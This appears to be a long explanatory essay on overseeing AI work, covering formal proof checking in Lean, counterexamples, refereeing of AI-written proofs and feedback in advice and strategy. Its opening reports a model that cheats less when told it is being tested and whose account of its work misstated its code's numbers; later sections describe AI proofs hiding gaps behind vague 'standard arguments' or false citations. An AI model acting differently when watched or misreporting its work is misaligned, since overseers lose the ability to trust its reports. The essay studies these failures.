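Measured cheating rates may also be too low if models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes quick experiments with a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable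 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiments used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

The same post describes runs by Fable 5.2, on a wider set of tasks, that an automated grader had marked as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed from those in the code, and that the difference mattered. A reviewer could find this only by comparing the code with the account.

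### What it took to expose the errors

The original tests missed the wrong patches in these studies, but a better test was enough to expose many of them. Anyone can run the Django patches with a numeric password and see the error, regardless of their opinion of the code. Strengthening the tests cost Yu and colleagues only about $5 for each task on which they exposed at least one wrong patch.

However, Yu and colleagues needed the human developers' fix to create their mutants, and Wang and colleagues needed it for their comparisons. A programmer who asks an agent for something new has no such fix to compare the result with. They have to rely on other signals, such as an error hit by a customer whose password is a number, and these may take much longer to arrive.

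Running the code does not always show whether it is correct either. PatchDiff produced repeatable evidence that the 77 patches behaved differently from the human fixes. For 51 of them, the researchers still could not say whether the patch was wrong, because they did not know what the code was supposed to do.

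## Why do mathematical errors usually get found?

A mathematical claim normally states exactly what has to be true, so mathematicians seldom face the unclear requirements that left 51 of PatchDiff's patches undecided. But most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no number of successful tests can prove them. Errors still tend to be found because a computer can check each step of a formal proof, a single counterexample refutes a general claim, and people who solve the same problem separately can compare answers.

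### How a formal checker works

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

In Lean, the author writes a statement and then a proof of it. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Put into words, the Lean text could have three lines:

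1. For all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* is even and *b* is even, then *a* + *b* is even.
2. Take a number *r* with *a* = *r* + *r*, and a number *s* with *b* = *s* + *s*.
3. Then *r* + *s*, added to itself, gives *a* + *b*.

The first line is the statement and the other two are the proof. A number is even if it equals some number added to itself, so the second line only unpacks the definition. The third line gives *r* + *s* as the number the definition requires. Lean accepts this number if (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) equals (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which follows from the rules for rearranging sums.

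Suppose the author had offered *r* × *s* instead. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, then *r* is 1, *s* is 2, and *r* × *s* added to itself gives 4, but *a* + *b* is 6. No rule leads to the required equation, so Lean rejects the line and shows what remains unproved. In a proof sketch, the author could write that the sum is clearly even and most readers would let it pass, but Lean would still require a proof.

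Few people would want to write out every step at the level of logical rules, so authors use tactics, small programs that find the steps for them, such as the rearrangement in the third line. Each tactic produces a proof term, a full record of its part of the argument in Lean's basic logic. A separate program, the kernel, checks the proof term, and according to Lean's reference manual it does nothing else. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty proof term, the kernel rejects it. People therefore have to trust the small kernel, but not the much larger body of code that helped find the proof. Nor do they have to trust an AI model that writes Lean, because its mistakes normally lead to proofs that fail to compile.

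The kernel's input does not include the author's name or any explanation of why the argument ought to work. Human readers find it harder to ignore these. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise. Yet he gave up on fully understanding several famous results, and writes that sometimes you have to trust the authors and the other people who he hopes have read the paper. If those people are also relying on trust, an error can survive many approvals.

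A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every step, however plausible the step looks, so a subtle mistake is no more likely to get through than an obvious one. The AI judge that Rajput and colleagues tested, by contrast, missed more errors when they were harder to see.

An author who wants to deceive has other options, such as an instruction that makes Lean skip the kernel. Lean's manual therefore recommends extra precautions when a proof may be deliberately misleading. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, added in October 2026, that exports the finished proof and has the kernel check it again separately.

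Formal checking also works on proofs far too long for anyone to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean version in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, so he did not have to read all 13 million lines or take Anthropic's word for it.

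Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, three days later someone had reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of the report. Such a bug is easy to demonstrate once found, because a checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept anything, including 0 = 1.

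Lean's developers advise people to recheck proofs with checkers that other programmers have written independently, in the hope that no two share a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 such checkers. Claude wrote one of them under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not faults in the software that compiles and runs it.

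### One counterexample is enough

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and can be reversed.

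On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that breaks this rule, which he had found with the model Claude Fable. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others:

- first output: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- second output: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third output: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map ought to be reversible. But it sends three different points to the same place:

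| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Someone given only the output (−1/4, 0, 0) cannot tell which of the three points it came from. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables, but it remains open for two.

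A patient teenager could check the table. The determinant takes some calculus, but a computer can work it out from the short program in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, calls this "an extremely quick verification". He also thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because the determinant could have had well over a thousand terms besides the constant, and every one of them has to cancel. (The post puts the number at 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329, a slip that any reader can catch by redoing the sum.)

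Lean checks confirmed the counterexample on the day it was announced. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verified it in Isabelle, a different proof checker.

A counterexample also exposes earlier mistakes. If a reviewer had approved a proof of the conjecture for three variables, the table would show that the approval was wrong, even before anyone found the faulty step. To find that step, a reader could apply each line of the proof to Alpöge's map and look for the first line that is false.

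A failed step is less decisive than a counterexample, because it invalidates only the proof and the theorem may still be true. But it is still enough to get a paper retracted. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by mid-November three had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena.

Some false claims would be much harder to refute. The Collatz conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. If some number led into a different loop, anyone could confirm it by following the steps until a number repeated. But if a number's sequence grew forever, calculation alone could not show this, because the sequence might still come back down to 1 later. Someone would have to prove that it never does. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that extensive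 testing has found no counterexample of either kind.

### Comparing independent answers

A well-posed problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. People who work on it separately may well make mistakes, but different mistakes will seldom lead to the same wrong number.

Suppose an expert and an AI system each answer 1,000 such problems, each gets 100 wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on about 810 problems, only one will be wrong on about 180, and both will be wrong on about 10. If the possible wrong answers are varied enough, the two will disagree on nearly all of those 10 as well. Comparing the answers therefore flags about 190 problems, which include nearly every mistake either made, though it doesn't show which of them was wrong.

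Mathematical errors can be found in the overseer's work as well as the AI's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions used as the answer key, and nearly all the answers were numbers that an agent could not easily guess.

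OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search, got 49 of the 50 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

A faulty key can cause a right answer to be rejected, but it can also cause an oversight failure by letting a wrong answer pass. If an agent had made the same mistake as the expert, its answer would have matched the key and passed. The researchers would then have seen no disagreement and had no reason to recheck the key, so it may still contain errors of this kind.

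Theoretical physicists do not normally write formal proofs, and no kernel checked these answers. The experts could still find errors in them because a calculation can be redone. Someone who doubts a result can derive it again and look for the first line that differs from the agent's derivation. Getting another answer to compare is also cheap, since Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average.

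The arithmetic above assumed that errors are unrelated, and sometimes they aren't. On a problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 both took formulas from a paper on a similar five-dimensional problem and failed to adapt them. When the researchers switched off web search, both models and a third, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. Agents that have learned from the same papers can share a mistake, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is correct.

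Disagreement between answers can also come from a flaw in the question, so it clearly signals an error only when the question has a single answer. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers allowed for the different choices agents had made. The one problem Astra missed, which no other agent solved either, depends partly on wordplay in the question.

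Mathematicians also count it as evidence when several people reach the same result. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow any algorithm for a certain kind of logic problem must be. Within days Anthropic had released its own paper and two other researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The simpler proofs were follow-ups rather than blind attempts, but simplifying a proof requires working through the argument again. Fortnow had not verified the original but still thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

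### Proofs that a machine checks first

For most of the history of mathematics, mathematicians accepted a proof after other people had read it. With a formal checker, a proof can be accepted before other people read it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The theorem is that no method can compute the permanent of a square table of numbers (the sum of every product that takes one entry from each row and each column) using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

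Claude wrote the 70-page paper on VP ≠ VNP and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and no human mathematician had checked the proof when it was released, as Faisal reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Lean certifies such proofs considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a lower bound on the number of operations that is slightly weaker than Anthropic's but also exceeds every polynomial.

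By the next day, Fortnow had outlined Anthropic's argument in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Other proofs are harder to read. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, as finding the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

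People could verify proofs without understanding them long before Lean existed. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. A formal checker like Lean can do that checking, but mathematicians still have to work out why the argument succeeds and what else it might be good for. Someone must also confirm that the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper.

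Much new mathematics also comes without a formal proof. Only about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with any Lean code, and the three retracted papers had none.

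## When does a wrong proof escape detection?

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave some steps to the reader. A reader who cannot fill in one of those steps may have found an error or may know less than the author. If nobody can tell which, a wrong proof can remain accepted for years.

### A step too vague to refute

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI system offers this proof sketch that there are infinitely many pairs of them:

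1. There are infinitely many primes, and they become rarer only slowly.
2. By a standard density argument, pairs that differ by 2 must therefore keep occurring.
3. So there are infinitely many twin primes.

Line 1 is true and line 3 only restates line 2, so the proof depends entirely on the "standard density argument". Calculation cannot expose a mistake here, because however far a computer searched without finding another pair, more could exist beyond that point.

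A reader objects that other sets of numbers become rarer just as slowly and contain no such pairs. The system replies that its argument uses special properties of the primes as well as their density. The reader points out that the usual theorems about how primes are spread out do not produce pairs. The system then says the argument needs a refined version of those theorems, which experts will recognize. Each reply changes the meaning of "standard density argument", so each objection addresses an argument the system no longer claims to have made. A human author could do the same in good faith, because someone sure that a step works will naturally assume the reader has misunderstood it.

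Suppose the reader insists on a precise lemma, a smaller result that the main proof can rely on. The system offers the lemma that if a set of whole numbers has at least as many members below every large number as the primes do, then it contains infinitely many pairs that differ by 2.

This lemma is false. The multiples of 3 make up a third of all whole numbers, far more than the primes do, and no two of them differ by 2. Anyone can check this counterexample in a minute, and the system can't answer that the reader has misunderstood. It can add a condition and try again, but readers can test the new lemma too. There may still be infinitely many twin primes, since the counterexample only shows that this argument doesn't prove it.

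Asking for a lemma also shifts the work from the reader to the system. The system has to produce one argument, so the reader no longer has to rule out every argument that anyone might call standard.

### Proofs that convince on a first reading

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five problems from their field, combinatorial optimization. They expected that a strong student could solve them all within a day. GPT-5's proofs for three of the problems were nearly correct, and one of these refuted the researchers' conjecture. The proofs for the other two looked convincing, and only a detailed examination revealed deep flaws.

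One of those flaws involved a formula for the least that an algorithm could achieve. The formula included a factor that is almost always below 1, and GPT-5 dropped it, even while noting that it was at most 1. This is the same mistake as concluding that a worker who earns at least 0.8 × £1,000 must earn at least £1,000. Elsewhere, GPT-5 justified a doubtful inequality with a reason that supported a different one.

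A confident label did not show whether a step was right. In one of the nearly correct proofs, GPT-5 relied on "the standard mask bound". Feldman and Karbasi knew of no bound by that name, but the formula was correct.

The researchers could list the mistakes line by line because they had asked for a full proof and the model had written out its formulas. They were also specialists in the subject, and checking took so long that they limited the study to five problems and one model. Bowkis and colleagues cite these proofs as an example of errors AI systems already make in research. They consider many such errors relatively easy to catch for now, but warn that this could change as people give AI agents work that is harder to verify.

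On 5 February 2026, a group of mathematicians began a more public test called First Proof by releasing ten problems they had solved but not yet published. They released their solutions on 14 February. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the AI models that the organizers tried produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

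OpenAI posted ten proofs from an internal model on the day the solutions came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February the company had cut its list to five, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains. It had thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI does not credit any one person with finding the flaw.

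That error lasted less than a week in public, but the conditions were unusually good for finding it. The organizers had correct solutions to compare with the AI's proofs, and many mathematicians were looking at the same ten problems at once. Even so, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the organizers never officially verified the February submissions. Google's system Aletheia seemed to have solved six problems, but experts disagreed about one of its proofs.

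### What referees do with a missing step

In June 2026, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves on the second batch of problems and recruited 30 expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). At least two referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. The editors made the final decisions, passing 17 solutions and failing 22, although in several of the 22 the AI system had admitted that its proof was incomplete.

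The referees kept meeting the same pattern. The systems proved routine parts in meticulous detail and then hurried past the hardest step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. Four of the failed solutions differ in how much the referees could establish about the step in question:

| Solution | What the AI system offered | What the referees established |
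|---|---|---|
| Problem 3, UCLA's system | A precise lemma | The lemma is false, because they constructed a counterexample |
| Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A precise lemma, with citations | The cited papers do not contain it, and a slightly weaker version would give a form of an open conjecture |
| Problem 8, ProofCouncil | A definite claim, cited as a known fact | The claim is not in the literature, but it is probably true |
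| Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A vague paragraph about standard arguments | The standard arguments are not enough, so the main step is missing |

The referees spent a lot of time trying to prove ProofCouncil's claim; they had some ideas but found no proof. They then debated whether to reject the solution or allow major revisions. An overseer who rejected a proof only after someone had shown that it contained a false mathematical claim would have rejected the UCLA system's solution and accepted the other three.

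First Proof's rules make the author responsible for gaps. A solution with a gap could pass only if the referee was confident that an expert could fill it and that nobody would need to review the repair. Authors therefore risk rejection when they are vague, but referees will also sometimes reject a proof whose unexplained step is true.

A false citation is usually easier to check than a vague step. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. That paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.

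Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, applied a similar burden of proof to an AI judge. Sun collected 21 proofs that experts had already assessed, mostly AI and human solutions to First Proof problems. Ten were invalid, and an AI judge that considered each proof as a whole caught eight of them. The two it missed made rigorous-looking but false claims about advanced mathematics, where the model's knowledge was weak.

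Sun then had the model expand every step and give either a proof or a precise citation for each outside result. The model could call a step flawed only if it could point to a specific error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. Any step it could neither complete nor refute stayed open, and a proof passed only when every step was complete. The model rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones, because specialists leave some conventions unstated. One proof assumed that a certain group was "linear", as researchers in that field normally do. The sample is too small for reliable error rates.

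Newer systems solve more of these problems. In the third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten correctly, two more than in the previous batch, according to First Proof (2026). The organizers also gave negative scores for wrong answers, so that leaving a question blank would score better than answering it wrongly. Every submission from the one system built on an open-weight model still contained major errors.

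Thirty experts took two days to grade that batch, which contained at most 50 solutions, from five systems working on ten problems. At that pace, they would need about a month for the 722 papers that OpenAI released that October, some of which are far longer. OpenAI made its three retractions within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 proofs had needed repairs within four days of the release, and adds that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. These figures depend on both how many errors the papers contain and how many people have had time to read them.

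### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An answer that matches the key does not show that the reasoning was sound.

Suppose a model must find the largest number *C* such that *a*² + *b*² is at least *C* × *ab* for all positive *a* and *b*. It tries *a* = *b* = 1, finds that *C* can be at most 2, and answers 2. The model has tested only one case, but its bad method goes unnoticed because the answer is correct. If the first expression is *a*² + 2*b*² instead, the same shortcut produces a visible error. It gives 3, but when *a* is 4 and *b* is 3, the left side is 34 and 3*ab* is 36.

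*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers turned olympiad-level inequalities into questions with checkable answers and gave them to 29 models. AI judges then looked for four kinds of flaw in the reasoning, including conclusions drawn from a few special cases. When an answer counted only if the reasoning also passed, scores fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and even leading models such as OpenAI's o1 scored below 10%. Those models are now old and the judges were also AI models, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much scores based on answers alone can exceed scores that also require sound reasoning.

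Referees found the same issue in First Proof's second batch. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it cannot. But at the key point of its proof, it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there may be exceptions with zero probability. Dealing with those exceptions was the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error.

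On problem 8, a yes-or-no question, one system tried to prove the wrong answer. The other three argued for the right answer, but none gave an acceptable proof. An overseer with only an answer key would have given all three full marks.

### What a formal checker can miss

A formal checker such as Lean does not accept an appeal to standard arguments in place of a proof. But it checks the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the one people had in mind.

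A documented case involves problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Suppose the bases are several different whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, and the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. Is every large enough whole number a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once?

A public library of formalized problems contained a Lean version of this question. The comment beside it gave the correct condition, "at least 1", but the Lean code had "equal to 1". The bases 3, 4 and 7 satisfy both conditions, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The bases 3, 4 and 5 give 13/12, so they satisfy only the intended condition. Lean could therefore accept a valid proof of the formal statement even though the proof did not cover the bases 3, 4 and 5.

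In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system. Alexeev noticed the slip and corrected the condition, and Aristotle proved the corrected version as well. A second mismatch was harder to see because the Lean code and the English wording both allowed the zeroth power, which made 1 a power of every base. Erdős and three co-authors had posed a harder version without such small powers in a 1996 paper. Within days, mathematicians discussing the result online pointed out that Aristotle's proof did not settle that version.

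People have to find mistakes like these by reading the formal statement and asking whether it means what they intended. This takes judgment, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. One paper in OpenAI's October release, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. Leech and colleagues put its formal statement at nine lines and note that it uses the standard library's definition of the function. A theorem about newer objects may need pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

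Added axioms are easier to find. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who adds "there are infinitely many twin primes" as an axiom can then prove it as a theorem in one line, and Lean will accept the proof. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, so anyone who runs the command will see the extra one.

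Faults in the checker itself are rarer. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture lasted only three days after the disproof appeared, partly because so few people believed it. A bug that let through a faulty proof of a result everyone expected would attract less suspicion.

### Kempe's map and Mochizuki's corollary

Human mathematicians have also approved wrong proofs of claims they expected to be true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Other mathematicians accepted it for 11 years.

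Kempe removed one region from the map, coloured the rest with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours, say red and green, along a connected chain of red and green regions. When the region had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works alone, but one can alter the chain that the other relies on. Two neighbouring regions may then end up with the same colour.

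The four-colour theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with the help of a computer in 1976, so nobody could have exposed the error in Kempe's proof by finding a map that needs five colours. The only possible counterexample was to his method. Percy Heawood published one in 1890, a map of 25 regions on which the method's two colour swaps interfere with each other. Kempe had described the swaps precisely enough for Heawood to carry them out, so there was little room for argument about what Kempe had meant. Kempe admitted the mistake, and Heawood used the sound part of the method to prove that five colours are always enough.

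No such example has settled the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, and roughly limits how often all three can be built from high powers of small primes. In 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers claiming to prove it. They ran to more than 500 pages and used a theory he had developed largely alone.

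In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that a step called Corollary 3.12 did not follow, and that small changes could not save the proof. Their analysis treated several copies of the same mathematical object as identical. Mochizuki replied that his argument depended on keeping the copies apart and that they had misunderstood the theory. Scholze and Stix maintained that keeping the copies apart made no difference. In 2021 a Kyoto journal, of which Mochizuki was chief editor, published the papers after a review in which he took no part. Some mathematicians, mainly around Kyoto, accepted the proof, while many number theorists elsewhere did not.

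Mochizuki's papers contain far more detail than a proof sketch, but his critics ran into a similar difficulty. They thought they had found a false step, and he replied that they were objecting to a different argument. Asking more experts, the usual remedy, did not help because the two sides disagreed about who understood the theory well enough to judge it.

A formal proof of Corollary 3.12 would resolve the dispute over Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, if both sides first agreed on the definitions. A failed attempt to write one would be less conclusive because Mochizuki's supporters could blame the translation, though they would then have to identify the line that the translators got wrong. A different proof of the conjecture would not resolve the dispute, just as Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem did not make Kempe's earlier argument valid.

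## What is missing in advice, writing, strategy and ethics?

Mochizuki and his critics disagree about Corollary 3.12, but they agree that a proof has to follow from its definitions, and a formal checker could in principle settle the matter. An overseer who approves a career plan or a speech seldom has such a test. A failure is loud when an independent signal of it appears soon, can be traced to the output, and means the same thing to competent judges. Advice, writing, strategy and ethics fall short of these conditions in different ways.

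| Field | Independent signal | Speed | Traceable to the output | Agreement on what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Crashes, failed tests | Often hours | Usually, to a change or a line | Usually |
| Mathematics | Formal checker, counterexample | Seconds to years | Usually, to a step | Nearly always |
| Advice | Weak, because people see one path and the advice may change them | Days to decades | Seldom | Often |
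| Writing | For facts and effects, but not for style | Reactions at once, effects later | Reactions yes, effects seldom | Often not |
| Strategy | Sales, profits, election results | Often years | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Ethics | For factual claims only | Facts may come soon | Often, for consequences | Not when values conflict |

Each row describes the typical case and has exceptions. For example, a recipe is a kind of advice, but a cook who follows one that calls for too much salt will discover the mistake on tasting the dish.

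### Advice: people see only the path they took

Suppose a nurse asks an AI system whether to take a better-paid job in another city. The system recommends the move, she goes, and a year later she is fairly content. She can't find out how the year would have gone if she had stayed. If she would have been much happier at home, the advice was bad, but she has no reason to suspect it.

Collecting more cases like hers does not solve the problem. Suppose the system advises 100 nurses to move, all of them do, and 70 end up satisfied. That looks respectable, but if 80 of them would have been satisfied had they stayed, the advice left ten fewer people satisfied, and the record would still show 70 successes. To see the difference, the developer would need to know about similar nurses who stayed.

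*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes when people can learn from experience. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgments that led to them, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. The main example is a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, which is a large part of the evidence. The people hired may also get excellent mentors, who improve their work and make the test look better than it is. Because these distortions are systematic, a larger sample may not help.

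Advice can suffer from both problems. The missing evidence is what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. The special treatment is the advice itself, which can change the person who later judges it. If an AI system encourages someone to break off contact with a brother, that person may come to see the brother as the system described him, and may thank the system a year later. The gratitude would be sincere, but the advice would have partly caused it, so it would not be an independent check on whether the advice was good.

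Hogarth's original example of a wicked environment was a physician who spread typhoid while confirming his own diagnoses. Hogarth and colleagues add that he worked in a New York hospital, was known for spotting the disease early, and was always right. The medical writer Lewis Thomas called him a "more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary". His feedback was quick and clear, since the patients did have typhoid. To discover his mistake, he would have had to make some predictions without touching the patients and then see how many fell ill. A developer who surveys only the users who followed a system's advice has a similar problem.

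Even good feedback does not always reduce an adviser's confidence. Kahneman and Klein describe Kahneman's early work for the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. The army tracked how its candidates did, but most people who ask an AI system for advice never report what happened.

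### Writing: the reader's reaction is both the product and the test

A joke works if people laugh at it, and no further fact could show that they were wrong to laugh. If the overseer shares the audience's sense of humour, the overseer's approval is close to the ground truth.

One objection to the idea that open-ended work fails quietly is that a lot of writing is easy to judge. Most readers can tell a clumsy paragraph from a graceful one in seconds. Bowkis and colleagues concede that some things are easy to judge, giving the example of spotting a bus in a photograph.

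The objection is right about style, but most writing also has a purpose beyond style. *LLM verification* (2025), an essay on how language models affect the checking of work, separates internal properties, which are easy to check because human judgment is the ground truth, from external ones, which take a lot of work to check because the ground truth is in the world. For example, a reader can judge at once whether a hospital leaflet about a new medicine is clear and kind. But someone has to look up the dose to know whether it is right, and someone has to follow the patients to know whether the leaflet helps them take the medicine properly. A badly wrong dose may well come to light, but if the leaflet leads a few more patients than necessary to stop their treatment early, probably no one will notice.

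An overseer may check the style and believe that they have checked the rest. Kahneman and Klein describe attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When people hear that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four, most guess that her university grades are as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is a poor guide to university grades. An overseer who has to decide whether a briefing is correct could similarly judge whether it reads well instead.

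Kahneman and Klein also note that people's confidence often depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. Weak, repetitive evidence therefore tends to make people too confident. A fluent briefing that states one poorly supported claim four different ways could easily have this effect, and language models are very good at restating a claim.

Polished prose may once have suggested that the author had been careful, but it is a much weaker sign now that anybody can produce it in seconds. *LLM verification* predicts that the author's reputation will matter less for internal properties, which readers can check for themselves, and more for external ones. The essay contrasts mathematics and machine learning, where even an unqualified person can verify a breakthrough, with softer disciplines such as economics, where this has been much harder.

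Judgments of style are also limited because an overseer usually reads one piece at a time. A reader may enjoy the opening line of a cover letter, but an employer who has seen the same opening in forty other letters that week may not. The people who approved those letters each made a reasonable judgment, but none of them could see the other letters.

### Strategy: results come late, are few and depend on luck

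Unlike a joke, a business plan can be tested by something other than opinion. A company that hires an incompetent head of marketing will eventually notice that it has no customers. Some people conclude that bad strategy becomes obvious just as bad code does, only more slowly.

Feedback on strategy is scarce as well as slow, and luck heavily affects the results. Suppose a good strategist's decisions succeed 60% of the time and a poor one's 40%, and a company thinks it equally likely that it has hired either. Each success multiplies the odds that the strategist is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. To be 95% sure that the strategist is good, the company needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes eight more successes than failures. A good strategist gains only two successes over failures in every ten decisions on average, so the company will typically have to watch about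 40 decisions. At one major decision a year, that takes 40 years, while a programmer can run 300 tests in a morning.

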